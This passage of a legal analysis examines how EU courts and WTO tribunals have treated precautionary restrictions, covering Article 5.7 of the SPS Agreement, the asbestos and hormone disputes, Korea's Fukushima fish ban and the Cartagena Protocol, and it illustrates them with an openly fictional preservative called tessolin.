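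In *Titanium Dioxide*, an article from a law firm that advises industry, Kila (2025) welcomes the judgment as proof that uncertainty is not a "blanket justification" for regulation. That reading is reasonable, but the judgment did not find that the pigment is safe. The General Court had also held that, to be classified as a carcinogen, a substance must cause cancer through its own properties, not merely because a large amount of dust overloads the lungs. The Court of Justice did not rule on that point, which also matters for other dusts.

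### How much the courts defer

Together, the judgments require an authority to have a scientific evaluation that is as complete as the circumstances allow and shows a plausible risk. The authority's response must be proportionate and open to review.

A ban on tessolin would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. The tumours in rats make the risk more than conjecture, and the government could act despite the conflicting study. But it would have to explain why it gave weight to the worrying study, consider a lower residue limit, and compare the cost of the substitute preservative with the benefits of a ban. If its scientists failed to discuss whether findings at the rats' high doses apply to the amounts in bread, the government could lose for the same reason the Commission lost over titanium dioxide.

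Critics think the test is too easy to pass. Judges usually intervene only if an institution has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. Ferri, drawing on earlier scholars, argues that the early judgments in effect treated uncertainty as the absence of full safety. Since scientists disagree about most risks, an authority could invoke precaution almost whenever it liked. The principle has also spread beyond dangerous products. In 2023 the Court of Justice relied on precaution when it accepted that Belgium could restrict travel during the COVID-19 pandemic. This was the first time the Court had used the principle to limit the free movement of people.

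Segnana defends the courts' approach, arguing that only politicians can decide which risks a society should accept, but that judges can still prevent arbitrary decisions by insisting on independent scientific advice and proper reasons. The annulments over fipronil and titanium dioxide support this defence, because in both cases the court found a gap in the authority's work without deciding how dangerous the substance was.

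The courts have not always enforced procedural requirements strictly. In *Pfizer*, the scientific committee never gave a reasoned opinion on the experiment with live rats, and the other committee that examined it was not independent. The court called the circumstances exceptional and excused the omission, because the institutions already knew enough to judge the study for themselves. A company could fairly ask why the court excused that omission when the failure to address clumping led to the annulment of the titanium dioxide classification. One possible answer is that the Council in *Pfizer* also had other studies and an earlier opinion, while the titanium dioxide classification depended on the committee's calculation.

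A company that wins on procedure may also get only temporary relief. The 2025 judgment does not prevent the committee from examining how titanium dioxide particles clump, explaining its choice of density and recommending the same classification again.

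## Temporary bans and thin evidence in WTO cases, 1999 to 2019

WTO panels cannot apply the precautionary principle directly, whereas European judges can because it is part of EU law. The panels' closest equivalent is Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which lets a government adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment. Europe did not rely on it in the hormones case it lost in 1998. Japan tried to rely on it twice, in disputes over fruit pests and apple disease, and Europe then used it as the basis for most of its revised hormone ban.

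### The four conditions

The WTO Appellate Body's *Japan* (1999), a ruling on fruit imports, divides Article 5.7, an exception to the agreement's evidence rules, into four conditions (paragraph 89):

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the restriction on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective risk assessment.
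4. It reviews the restriction within a reasonable period of time.

The government must meet the first two conditions when it adopts the restriction, and the other two for as long as the restriction is in place. If it fails to meet any one of the four, the exception does not apply.

The case was about the codling moth, whose larvae bore into fruit. Japan banned American apples, cherries, walnuts and five other crops that might carry the moth. It would lift the ban on a crop if the exporting country showed that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, was as safe as the ban. But Japan required separate tests for each variety, so growers who had shown that the gas worked on one apple variety had to run more tests before selling another in Japan.

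Test results differed between varieties, but nothing showed that the varieties caused the differences. The panel found no rational relationship between the evidence and the testing rule, and the Appellate Body agreed. Japan argued that Article 5.7 still covered the rule. It claimed that only the article's first two conditions mattered, and that in any case it was gathering information through its experience with successful imports.

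The Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It accepted that Article 5.7 prescribes no research method and requires a country only to "seek" information, not to get results. But the information has to be relevant to the risk assessment, and Japan had not investigated whether a fruit's variety changes how well fumigation works (paragraph 92). Japan had also taken too long. The time allowed depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get, and here it was relatively easy, yet Japan had not reviewed the rule in the four years since the SPS Agreement took effect (paragraph 93). Japan dropped the tests at the end of 1999.

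A government that provisionally banned tessolin, the fictional grain preservative, would therefore need a research plan that addressed the reason for the ban. Studies of whether residues in bread can cause tumours would count, but statistics on grain imports would not. The government could defend a much longer provisional ban if the necessary study had to follow people for 15 years than if a six-month laboratory test could answer the question.

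### Uncertain evidence and insufficient evidence

Japan's second case concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. Japan admitted American apples only from designated orchards, which had to be free of the disease, surrounded by a buffer zone and inspected several times a year. The United States argued that ripe apples with no symptoms do not spread fire blight. The panel's scientific advisers considered the risk negligible, and the panel found Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to it.

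Japan again cited Article 5.7 as a fallback. It distinguished "new uncertainty", which arises when someone identifies a new risk, from "unresolved uncertainty", which persists despite years of research. It argued that fire blight was in the second group because nobody had fully traced how the disease crosses oceans.

The WTO Appellate Body ruled in 2003 that Article 5.7 depends on "the insufficiency of scientific evidence", and that this is not the same as scientific uncertainty (paragraph 184). Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, either quantitative or qualitative (paragraph 179). Scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years, and the panel had found that they had produced plenty of good evidence. The exception did not apply because an assessment was possible.

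The Appellate Body accepted, however, that Article 5.7 can apply even where extensive research has not produced reliable results (paragraph 185). For example, if 40 studies of tessolin all used a test that cannot detect liver tumours, the evidence would still be insufficient. If instead three sound studies found no tumours and one found a few, some doubt would remain, but scientists could weigh the studies and assess the risk.

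Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to a lack of full scientific certainty, which describes both examples, but Article 5.7 covers only the first. In the second, the government has to write a risk assessment, though it may base that assessment on the minority study if respected scientists support the study.

Japan lost on its risk assessment too. Its 1999 study considered apples together with all the other plants that can carry fire blight, without estimating the danger from apples alone. The Appellate Body found it too general, applying the specificity requirement from the hormones ruling (paragraphs 202 and 203). There was enough evidence to rule out the exception, but Japan had not used it to produce an adequate assessment. A government can lose on both points when others have done the research and it has not yet done its own analysis.

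The SPS Agreement also sets a stricter standard for pests and plant diseases than for food. A government must evaluate the "potential" for harm from a toxin in food, but the "likelihood" that a pest will enter and spread. Earlier rulings interpreted likelihood as probability, so showing that fire blight could arrive on an apple was not enough.

The case against Japan's restrictions on apple imports did not require proof that Japan was protecting its own growers. Neven and Weiler emphasise in their commentary on the case, *Japan*, that the SPS Agreement restrains governments even where there is no discrimination or protectionism. A sincere but poorly supported precaution can therefore break the rules. After a second panel rejected its revised import restrictions in 2005, Japan relaxed them.

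### Asbestos, a documented hazard

France banned asbestos at the start of 1997. Canada, which mined chrysotile, or white asbestos, challenged the ban at the WTO. The SPS Agreement did not apply because chrysotile was used mostly in cement products, not food. The main dispute was under the GATT, which forbids governments from treating imports worse than "like" domestic products unless an exception applies, such as the one for health in Article XX(b).

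Canada argued that chrysotile was "like" the cellulose, glass and plastic fibres that were replacing it. The panel agreed, and refused to consider health risks at that stage. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2001, reasoning that a fibre's capacity to cause cancer is one of its physical properties and probably matters to buyers. International bodies had recognised chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977, and the panel's experts confirmed that the cancers it causes are almost always fatal (paragraph 135). Canada had offered no evidence of what buyers wanted, so it had not shown that the products were "like".

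The Appellate Body also upheld the panel's finding that Article XX(b) would justify the ban. Canada had objected that France did not quantify the risk from cement products containing chrysotile, but the Appellate Body answered that the GATT allows a government to assess a risk qualitatively. It also rejected Canada's milder alternative of "controlled use", safety rules for people who work with asbestos, because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease and these rules would have left some workers and home renovators exposed. Kazan-Allen, in *WTO Upholds French Ban on Chrysotile*, welcomed the decision as a "landmark verdict" for countries that want to prohibit carcinogens.

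France won over asbestos, and Europe had lost over hormones, because their evidence differed. The absence of a figure does not explain the outcomes, since the SPS Agreement does not require one either. Researchers had linked cancer to breathing chrysotile fibres, whereas Europe's studies had linked it to hormones in general and not to residues in beef. The asbestos ban was therefore more prevention than precaution, and the case supports banning known hazards outright much better than it supports banning suspected ones.

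The Appellate Body also held that the ban was a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement, which covers product rules in general. It did not decide whether the ban complied with that agreement, because the panel had not examined the question.

### Europe's provisional hormone bans

After losing in 1998, Europe commissioned 17 studies on the six hormones. Its scientific committee on veterinary matters reviewed them in 1999 and twice more by 2002. It found evidence that oestradiol-17β can damage DNA, and concluded that no dose could be considered safe. For the other five hormones, it considered the information inadequate to complete a risk assessment. Europe therefore defended the 2003 law's permanent ban on oestradiol-17β with a risk assessment under Article 5.1, and its provisional bans on the other five under Article 5.7.

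Europe announced that it now complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their retaliatory tariffs, but neither asked a panel to examine the new law. Europe then filed a complaint about the tariffs, and so had to argue as the complainant that its ban was lawful. A panel ruled against the ban in March 2008, and Europe appealed.

Europe had a weak case for claiming that the evidence on the five hormones was insufficient. The joint expert committee that advises Codex had already assessed all five, and Codex had set standards for four of them. Europe itself had argued in the 1990s that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment. To rely on Article 5.7, it had to explain why the evidence was no longer sufficient.

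Both sides accepted that this could happen, and Canada gave the example of new data showing harm at lower doses. The two sides disagreed about how much new evidence it would take. The panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that calls into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge", and found that Europe did not have it for any of the five hormones.

The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008) reversed that finding. It placed scientific change on a spectrum, from small advances that leave earlier conclusions intact to rare revolutions that overturn a field. It read the panel as requiring a revolution and called that standard "too inflexible". A government may act provisionally once new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment, even if the new evidence does not replace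 the old.

One of Europe's examples shows how the two tests differ. In 1994 researchers led by Klein published a method of measuring oestradiol in blood that was about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. Using it, they found much less of the hormone in young children than scientists had assumed. A serving of beef that added one unit of hormone, for example, would be a 1 per cent increase for a child whose body makes 100 units, but a 10 per cent increase if it makes only 10. If the new measurements were right, the earlier assessments might have underestimated the effect on children.

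The panel dismissed the study because nobody had validated the method and because it measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further. Several of the panel's own experts considered the older data on children unreliable or in need of checking. Even Dr Boobis, who doubted Klein's very low figures, accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had believed. Europe had also relied on doubts about children's natural hormone levels when it refused to set a safe dose for any of the six hormones. The Appellate Body found that the panel had used too strict a test to reject the study, but it did not find that the study made the evidence insufficient.

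The Appellate Body also gave international standards less weight. An assessment by the Codex advisers is evidence that a risk assessment is possible, but it is not conclusive, because the science may have changed since. A country that wants more protection than Codex offers may also need to study other questions. In the tessolin case, for example, a government that wants to protect infants might find the evidence insufficient, even though Codex had enough to set a limit for adults.

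The Appellate Body kept several limits on Article 5.7. Scientists can always do more research, so the possibility of further studies does not make the evidence insufficient. A government must already have some evidence of a risk before it restricts a product, even provisionally. It should also be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them. In an emergency, panels should take the urgency into account when judging those steps.

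Europe has the most difficulty with the requirement that insufficient evidence be a temporary condition. The Appellate Body called insufficiency a "transitory" state that lasts until the government obtains the missing evidence. Europe's bans on the five hormones have now been provisional for 23 years. A government isn't responsible if research fails to produce an answer, but the longer a ban lasts, the harder it is to argue that more research will supply the missing evidence.

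### How far panels may judge the science

For oestradiol-17β, Europe had a risk assessment, and the dispute was over how closely the panel could examine it. The panel consulted six scientists individually. Where they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported. It decided that the evidence did not support Europe's conclusions.

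The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel had gone beyond its role. A panel may not decide whether a risk assessment is correct. It has to decide whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment (paragraph 590). Paragraph 591 sets out the steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis for the restriction, which may be a minority view.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the field's standards of rigour.
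3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the restriction.

The panel's experts can help with each step, but the panel should not ask whether the experts would have reached the same conclusion (paragraph 592). Three of them had agreed that oestradiol residues in beef posed no appreciable risk of cancer, though the panel was not supposed to decide whether the residues posed such a risk.

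Europe held that no dose of oestradiol is safe, while the United States and Canada held that a safe dose exists and that the residues in beef are below it. Dr Cogliano testified that the evidence had demonstrated neither view and that both sides were relying on assumptions (paragraph 603). A panel that picks one of these assumptions replaces the government's judgement with its own. The Appellate Body criticised the panel for quoting this testimony without explaining how it fitted with the finding against Europe.

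Under this approach, much as in the EU courts' titanium dioxide case, judges may check an authority's reasoning for gaps but may not redo the science. The change helps a cautious government considerably, because it no longer has to persuade most of the panel's experts. Dr Guttenplan, one of the experts, thought that Europe had identified a reasonable potential for harm but had only weak evidence that the harm occurs. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have explained why this opinion did not support Europe. A government still needs an assessment of the right risk, though. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's requirement that Europe specifically evaluate residues in meat from treated cattle, the point on which Europe had lost ten years earlier.

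The Appellate Body also faulted the panel's choice of experts. Two of them, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had taken part in the work of the committee that advises Codex. Europe was challenging that committee's assessments, so the panel was asking the two experts to judge criticism of a body they had worked for. The Appellate Body ruled that this denied Europe a fair process. The rule is sound, but it could be hard to follow in a small field, where the people who know most about a risk have often helped write the official assessment of it.

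The Appellate Body reversed the panel on both kinds of ban but did not rule that either was lawful. It cannot hear new evidence or send a case back to the panel, and it considered the facts too contested to decide the matter itself. The 1998 ruling stayed in force. The Appellate Body recommended that the parties ask a compliance panel to settle the matter without delay, but no panel ever did.

### The beef quota

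The three governments negotiated instead. In January 2009 the United States announced a new list of European goods for retaliation, including a 300 per cent tariff on Roquefort cheese. In May it reached an agreement with the EU, which would admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef duty-free, provided the cattle had not received hormones. In return, the United States would drop the new tariffs and keep only some of the old ones. The quota rose to 45,000 tonnes in 2012, by which time the United States had lifted its remaining tariffs. Canada made a similar agreement in 2011, which added 3,200 tonnes.

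The agreement left Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef in place. In exchange, Europe opened an import quota that American ranchers could use only for beef from cattle raised without hormones. French cheesemakers and other European exporters no longer faced American retaliatory tariffs over the ban.

WTO rules against discrimination required Europe to open the quota to other countries that could supply the same kind of beef, and Australia, Uruguay and others took a growing share. The United States began the process of restoring its tariffs in December 2016, at the request of the American beef industry. A second agreement, signed in August 2019, reserved part of the quota for American beef, with the consent of the other main suppliers. The American share started at 18,500 tonnes in 2020 and reached its final level of 35,000 tonnes in 2026, about three times the whole quota that American and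 Canadian exporters shared in 1999.

The EU still bans hormone-treated beef, and no tribunal has decided whether the 2003 version of the ban is lawful. The settlement of the dispute suggests that a government can keep a disputed precautionary measure for decades if it is rich enough to compensate the countries that object. A poorer country with a smaller market would have less to offer in compensation.

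### Korea's ban on fish from Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan. South Korea began requiring extra tests on Japanese food that year and banned certain fish from certain areas in 2012. In September 2013, after reports that contaminated water was leaking into the sea, South Korea banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and widened its testing rules. Japan requested WTO consultations in May 2015.

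Japan argued that Korea's restrictions discriminated against Japanese fish, which by then was no more contaminated than fish from elsewhere, and that they limited trade more than necessary. Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement forbids a restriction if a significantly less restrictive one is reasonably available and would achieve the government's chosen level of protection. Japan did not argue that Korea lacked a risk assessment or scientific evidence.

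Korea's chosen level of protection required radioactivity in food to stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, to be as low as reasonably achievable and to give consumers a dose below 1 millisievert a year. Japan proposed that Korea instead test fish for caesium and reject any above a fixed limit. In February 2018 the panel found that this would keep the dose below 1 millisievert, and that Korea therefore did not need the ban. According to SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*, the panel objected to the extra tests of 2013 and to Korea's keeping the testing rules and bans of 2011 and 2012, but not to their initial adoption.

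The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) reversed the panel's main findings. The panel had accepted that Korea's goal had three elements but had tested Japan's proposal mainly against the numerical one. It had also compared the contamination measured in fish without taking proper account of conditions in the sea near Fukushima, which might affect future catches. The Appellate Body upheld a finding that Korea had not published its rules properly but did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

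This shows governments how to frame their goals. Suppose a government's only aim is to keep the lifetime cancer risk from tessolin below one in a million. An exporter can then propose a residue limit that meets the target. If the government also wants residues to be as low as reasonably achievable, the exporter has to show that no further reduction is reasonable, which is much harder. But a government may not define its level of protection so vaguely that nobody can apply the rules to it.

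In *Statement by Japan*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) complained that the Appellate Body had reversed the panel because of technical faults in the panel's reasoning and left the dispute unresolved. The complaint is fair, since after four years on the case Japan still did not know whether the ban broke the rules. Aju Daily reported that the Korean government had announced its restrictions would remain unchanged, including the ban on fish from the eight prefectures.

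The panel found that Korea's restrictions did not meet the four conditions of Article 5.7. The Appellate Body declared that this finding had no legal effect, because Japan had made no claim under the article and Korea had cited it only to help interpret other provisions.

### A defence that has never succeeded

No government has won a WTO case with an Article 5.7 defence. In addition to the Japanese cases, panels rejected the defence for several European countries' bans on genetically modified crops in 2006, American restrictions on Argentine beef in 2015 and a Russian ban on European pork in 2016. The table compares the measures discussed above.

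| Measure and year of final ruling | Defence | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's tests for each variety of fruit, 1999 | Article 5.7, as a fallback | Failed | Japan did not seek the relevant information or review the rule in time |
| France's asbestos ban, 2001 | GATT Article XX(b) | Succeeded | Chrysotile was a known carcinogen, and controlled use would not have met France's goal |
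| Japan's restrictions on apples, 2003 | Article 5.7, as a fallback | Failed | There was enough reliable evidence for a risk assessment |
| Europe's permanent ban on oestradiol-17β, 2008 | Risk assessment under Article 5.1 | Undecided | The panel judged the science itself and chose experts unfairly |
| Europe's provisional bans on five hormones, 2008 | Article 5.7 | Undecided | The panel demanded too much new evidence |
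| Korea's ban on fish from eight prefectures, 2019 | The ban was needed for Korea's level of protection | Undecided, and the ban stayed | The panel focused on only part of Korea's goal |

The conditions explain some of the failures. A government must have some evidence of danger but too little for an adequate assessment, and panels have often found that the available research was enough for one. Japan also used the article as a fallback for rules it had kept for years, after arguing that it had sufficient evidence, which made it hard to present the rules as temporary responses to a lack of evidence.

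These cases may also make Article 5.7 look weaker than it is. Governments seldom start a case over an emergency ban that may end in six months, so complaints usually concern restrictions that have lasted for years. By the time a panel rules, the defending government has had years to do research, and any delay counts against it.

The panel's treatment of Korea's early restrictions is consistent with this, although the panel was applying other articles. It accepted what Korea did in the first two years after the accident but objected to what Korea kept in place later. The Appellate Body lost its quorum eight months after the Korean ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. It therefore had little time to develop the law further, and never reached a verdict on a provisional ban under its own 2008 test for new evidence.

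## The Cartagena Protocol and the dispute over modified crops, 2000 to 2026

In its 1998 hormones ruling, the WTO Appellate Body suggested that governments could make precaution a defence by writing it clearly into a treaty's operative text. In 2000 they wrote it into the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty outside the WTO. The Protocol covers living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. In practice, these are mostly seeds and grain. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions on modified crops in 2003, the EU argued that the WTO should take the Protocol into account.

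### The bargain over seed and grain

American farmers began planting modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, the year the Protocol talks began. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, all farm exporters, formed the Miami Group, which wanted a narrow treaty that left WTO rights untouched. Many developing countries had no biosafety laws or laboratories, so most wanted a broad treaty that let importers refuse any modified organism. The EU wanted a precautionary clause in the operative text and opposed any wording that gave WTO rules priority over the treaty. The United States attended only as an observer because it had never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it had a great deal of influence through the other exporters.

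Governments planned to adopt the Protocol in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the talks collapsed, mainly over grain shipments and WTO rules. Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then chaired three rounds of informal talks in Montreal and Vienna. Governments adopted the final text in Montreal on 29 January 2000, as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000) records.

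Under the final text, exporters need an importing country's advance consent before they first ship a particular modified seed for planting. The Protocol does not require this consent for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. This exemption mattered a great deal to the Miami Group, because a single cargo of grain may mix the harvests of many farms. In return, the documents for these cargoes must state that the grain "may contain" living modified organisms. The EU and the developing countries got precautionary clauses for both seed and grain.

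### What an importing country may do

Suppose a company engineers wheat that makes tessolin, the fictional preservative, in its kernels. Before first exporting the seed, the company must notify the importing government and include any existing risk assessment. The government has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days to approve the seed, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a definite period. Missing a deadline does not count as consent.

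Article 10.6 contains the precautionary clause for seed. It applies when the extent of the possible harm to biological diversity, taking human health into account, is scientifically uncertain "due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge". This uncertainty "shall not prevent" the importing country from taking a decision, "as appropriate", to avoid or minimise the harm. Article 11.8 repeats the clause for grain.

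Unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, these clauses do not require the threatened harm to be serious or irreversible, or the response to be cost-effective. But they demand less of governments, because they only stop uncertainty from blocking a decision a government wants to take.

Article 10.6 also combines uncertainty with insufficient evidence, which the Appellate Body distinguished in the Japanese apples case, because it requires the uncertainty to result from insufficient information and knowledge. If ten sound studies of tessolin wheat disagreed, an exporter could argue that there was plenty of information, so the clause did not apply. The importing government could reply that because the studies conflict, it still doesn't know enough about how much harm to expect. No tribunal has decided which reading is right.

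The protocol sets a different procedure for grain. A country that approves a modified crop for its own market must inform the other parties within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database. Importing countries then decide under their own laws whether to accept the crop. A developing country that has no such law can declare that it will decide within 270 days, based on a risk assessment.

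### Risk assessment, review and social costs

A government cannot refuse tessolin seed just by citing Article 10.6. Article 15 requires it to make sure that someone carries out a "scientifically sound" risk assessment first. Under Annex III, the assessors identify any new traits that could cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, combine these into an overall risk estimate, and recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They have to compare the modified wheat with ordinary wheat and consider where farmers would grow it. If wild grasses there can cross with wheat, an assessment from a country without such grasses may not be enough.

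Annex III also provides that a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus should not necessarily be read as showing "a particular level of risk, an absence of risk, or an acceptable risk". An exporter therefore cannot treat missing studies as evidence of safety, nor can the importing country treat them as evidence of danger. The annex suggests that governments deal with uncertainty by requesting more information, managing the risk or monitoring the organism after its release.

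The Protocol makes it easier for importing countries to get data than it was in the hormones dispute, where the United States and Canada withheld their studies of the hormone MGA. Under Article 15, the importing country can require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and can make whoever sent the notification pay for it. Days spent waiting for further information the government has requested do not count toward the 270-day deadline. Companies may still protect trade secrets but may not keep a summary of the risk assessment confidential.

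Under Article 12, an importing country may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information. An exporter can request a review of a decision on seed if circumstances have changed or new evidence has appeared. The importing country must reply with reasons within 90 days, but it does not have to change the decision. Exporters have no equivalent right for decisions on grain.

These duties are lighter than the four conditions for a provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement.

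| Question | Seed under the Protocol | Grain under the Protocol | Provisional measure under the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the government have a risk assessment? | Yes | Only if it uses the procedure for developing countries without their own law | No, but it must rely on the available evidence |
| Must it look for the missing evidence? | No | No | Yes |
| Must it review its decision? | Only if the exporter gives new grounds | No | Yes, within a reasonable time |
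| Does it have a deadline for deciding? | 270 days, which it can extend | 270 days, under the same procedure for developing countries | No |

Article 26 also lets governments consider the social and economic effects of an organism's impact on biological diversity, especially with regard to that diversity's value to indigenous and local communities. A government could consider the loss of traditional wheat varieties if tessolin wheat might cross with them. The article gives less support to a government that only wants to protect its farmers from cheap imports, because the farmers' losses would not come from damage to biological diversity. Governments' use of Article 26 must also be "consistent with their international obligations", which include WTO rules.

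### Three recitals on other treaties

A savings clause sets out how a treaty relates to its parties' obligations under other treaties. The Miami Group wanted one that protected WTO rights, and the EU and most developing countries did not. The negotiators compromised by putting three statements, or recitals, in the preamble:

1. Trade and environment agreements should be "mutually supportive".
2. Nobody should read the Protocol as "implying a change in the rights and obligations" that a party already has under other agreements.
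3. The second recital "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

The second and third recitals support opposite conclusions about which treaty prevails in a conflict. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when two countries belong to two treaties on the same subject, the later one normally prevails unless it specifies that it is subject to the earlier one.

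Suppose two countries belong to both the WTO and the Protocol, and one refuses the other's tessolin wheat. The exporting country can cite the second recital to argue that its WTO rights are unchanged, including its right to insist that the importer seek the missing evidence and review the ban. The importing country can cite the third recital to argue that the Protocol is not subject to WTO law and, as the later treaty, prevails. The first recital gives a tribunal reason to look for a reading that satisfies both treaties, but it does not settle the dispute if no such reading exists.

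The negotiators took most of this formula from the 1998 Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. The formula allowed both sides to claim success in Montreal, but it gives tribunals very little guidance on how to apply it.

The operative text is clearer in places. Article 2.4 lets a party protect biological diversity more strictly than the Protocol requires, but only in accordance with its other obligations under international law. Article 26 has a similar condition, but the precautionary clauses, Articles 10.6 and 11.8, do not. A government therefore has a stronger legal case if it relies on those clauses than if it relies on its freedom to be stricter.

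Rivera-Torres (2003), in *The Biosafety Protocol and the WTO*, compared the two sets of rules and found few likely conflicts. This is plausible for seed, because both treaties call for a risk assessment. A conflict is more likely if a country keeps a ban on grain for years without doing research.

### The case against European restrictions

The EU approved modified crops one at a time. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Applications stopped reaching a final decision. Several governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. In May 2003 the United States asked for WTO consultations, alleging that the EU had applied a moratorium since October 1998 (InforMEA, *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*,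 2006). Canada and Argentina brought parallel complaints.

The dispute also concerned countries outside Europe. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict modified products.

In September 2006, the panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect in August 2003, although nobody had formally adopted one. It treated the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, so the EU did not need a risk assessment to justify it. But the SPS Agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay", and the moratorium broke that rule for at least one product. The panel also examined 27 individual applications and found undue delay in 24 of them, according to the case summary *EC*.

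The EU had argued that caution was sensible while the science was still developing. The panel accepted that governments may be cautious, but not that uncertainty by itself excuses a failure to decide. A government with doubts can refuse an application, approve it with conditions or approve it for a limited period. The Protocol would hardly have helped the EU on this point, because Article 10.6 protects a government that decides under uncertainty, and the EU had put off deciding for years.

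Some lawyers think the panel took too narrow a view of the moratorium. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance–Procedure Dichotomy Under the WTO SPS Agreement* argues that the moratorium amounted to a marketing ban on all modified products. The legal scholar Sungjoon Cho argues that by treating it as procedural, the panel avoided the harder question of whether it had a scientific basis, in a commentary for the American Society of International Law, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. Oddly, a government can therefore break fewer WTO rules by never deciding on an application than by openly refusing it without a risk assessment.

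The panel applied a stricter test to nine national bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, and found that none rested on an adequate risk assessment. The governments could not use the exception for provisional measures either, because there was enough evidence to assess the risks. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the products before the EU approved them, and their favourable opinions became evidence against the member states, much as the Codex experts' assessments had counted against Europe in the hormones case.

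The EU argued that the panel should not rule on the moratorium because it was already over, as shown by the EU's approval of two products in 2004. The panel ruled on it anyway, and recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with WTO rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe or whether the EU's approval system is lawful.

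### Why the panel did not apply the Protocol

The EU's argument about the Protocol depended on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". If the Protocol is such a rule, a panel has to consider it when deciding, for example, what counts as insufficient evidence under the SPS Agreement. A trade-law blog post, *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006), noted that this panel was the first to define which rules the article covers.

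The WTO panel agreed that the Protocol was a rule of international law. The disagreement was over the words "the parties", which could mean the parties to the dispute, here the EU and the three complainants, or all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, here every WTO member. The panel chose the second meaning (paragraphs 7.68 to 7.70 of its report). It noted that the Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state bound by the treaty, and uses "the parties to a dispute" in another article when it means only the disputing states.

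The Protocol clearly did not meet this test. The United States had not signed it, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it. The Protocol had also come into force only on 11 September 2003, two weeks after the WTO set up the panel. The EU argued that the United States, by contributing to the Biosafety Clearing-House, had shown that it did not object to the Protocol's approach, but the panel did not think that sharing information made the treaty apply to a country that had never joined. The panel also set aside the Convention on Biological Diversity, because the United States had signed but not ratified it.

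The panel concluded only that it was not required to take the Protocol into account. It added that a panel may use other treaties, like dictionaries, as evidence of what words ordinarily mean. In an earlier case about shrimp, the Appellate Body had used environmental treaties this way to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" include living creatures. In this case, the panel considered the provisions the EU had listed but did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on them. The EU's argument failed partly because the EU had not explained how those provisions would change the meaning of any particular WTO rule.

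The environmental groups Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Europe and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy objected strongly, saying that the ruling undermined the Protocol, according to Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*. Lawyers worried more about the phrase "all WTO members". The WTO has more than 160 members, and if even one stays out of a treaty, panels have no duty to consider it. Some members, such as Taiwan, cannot join UN treaties, so hardly any environmental treaty could qualify. A 2006 study for the UN's International Law Commission, led by the jurist Martti Koskenniemi, warned that this reading would cut WTO law off from other treaties as the WTO gained members.

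The panel reasonably answered part of this criticism by asking why a country would agree to let treaties it had rejected change the meaning of one it had accepted. The United States had chosen to stay out of the Protocol, and it would have been unfair to let the Protocol reduce its WTO rights. But this argument does not explain why the United States' absence should matter in a dispute between two Protocol members, such as Brazil and Kenya. The best argument for the panel's reading in such a case is consistency, since otherwise the same sentence of the SPS Agreement could have different meanings in Brazil's disputes with Kenya and with the United States.

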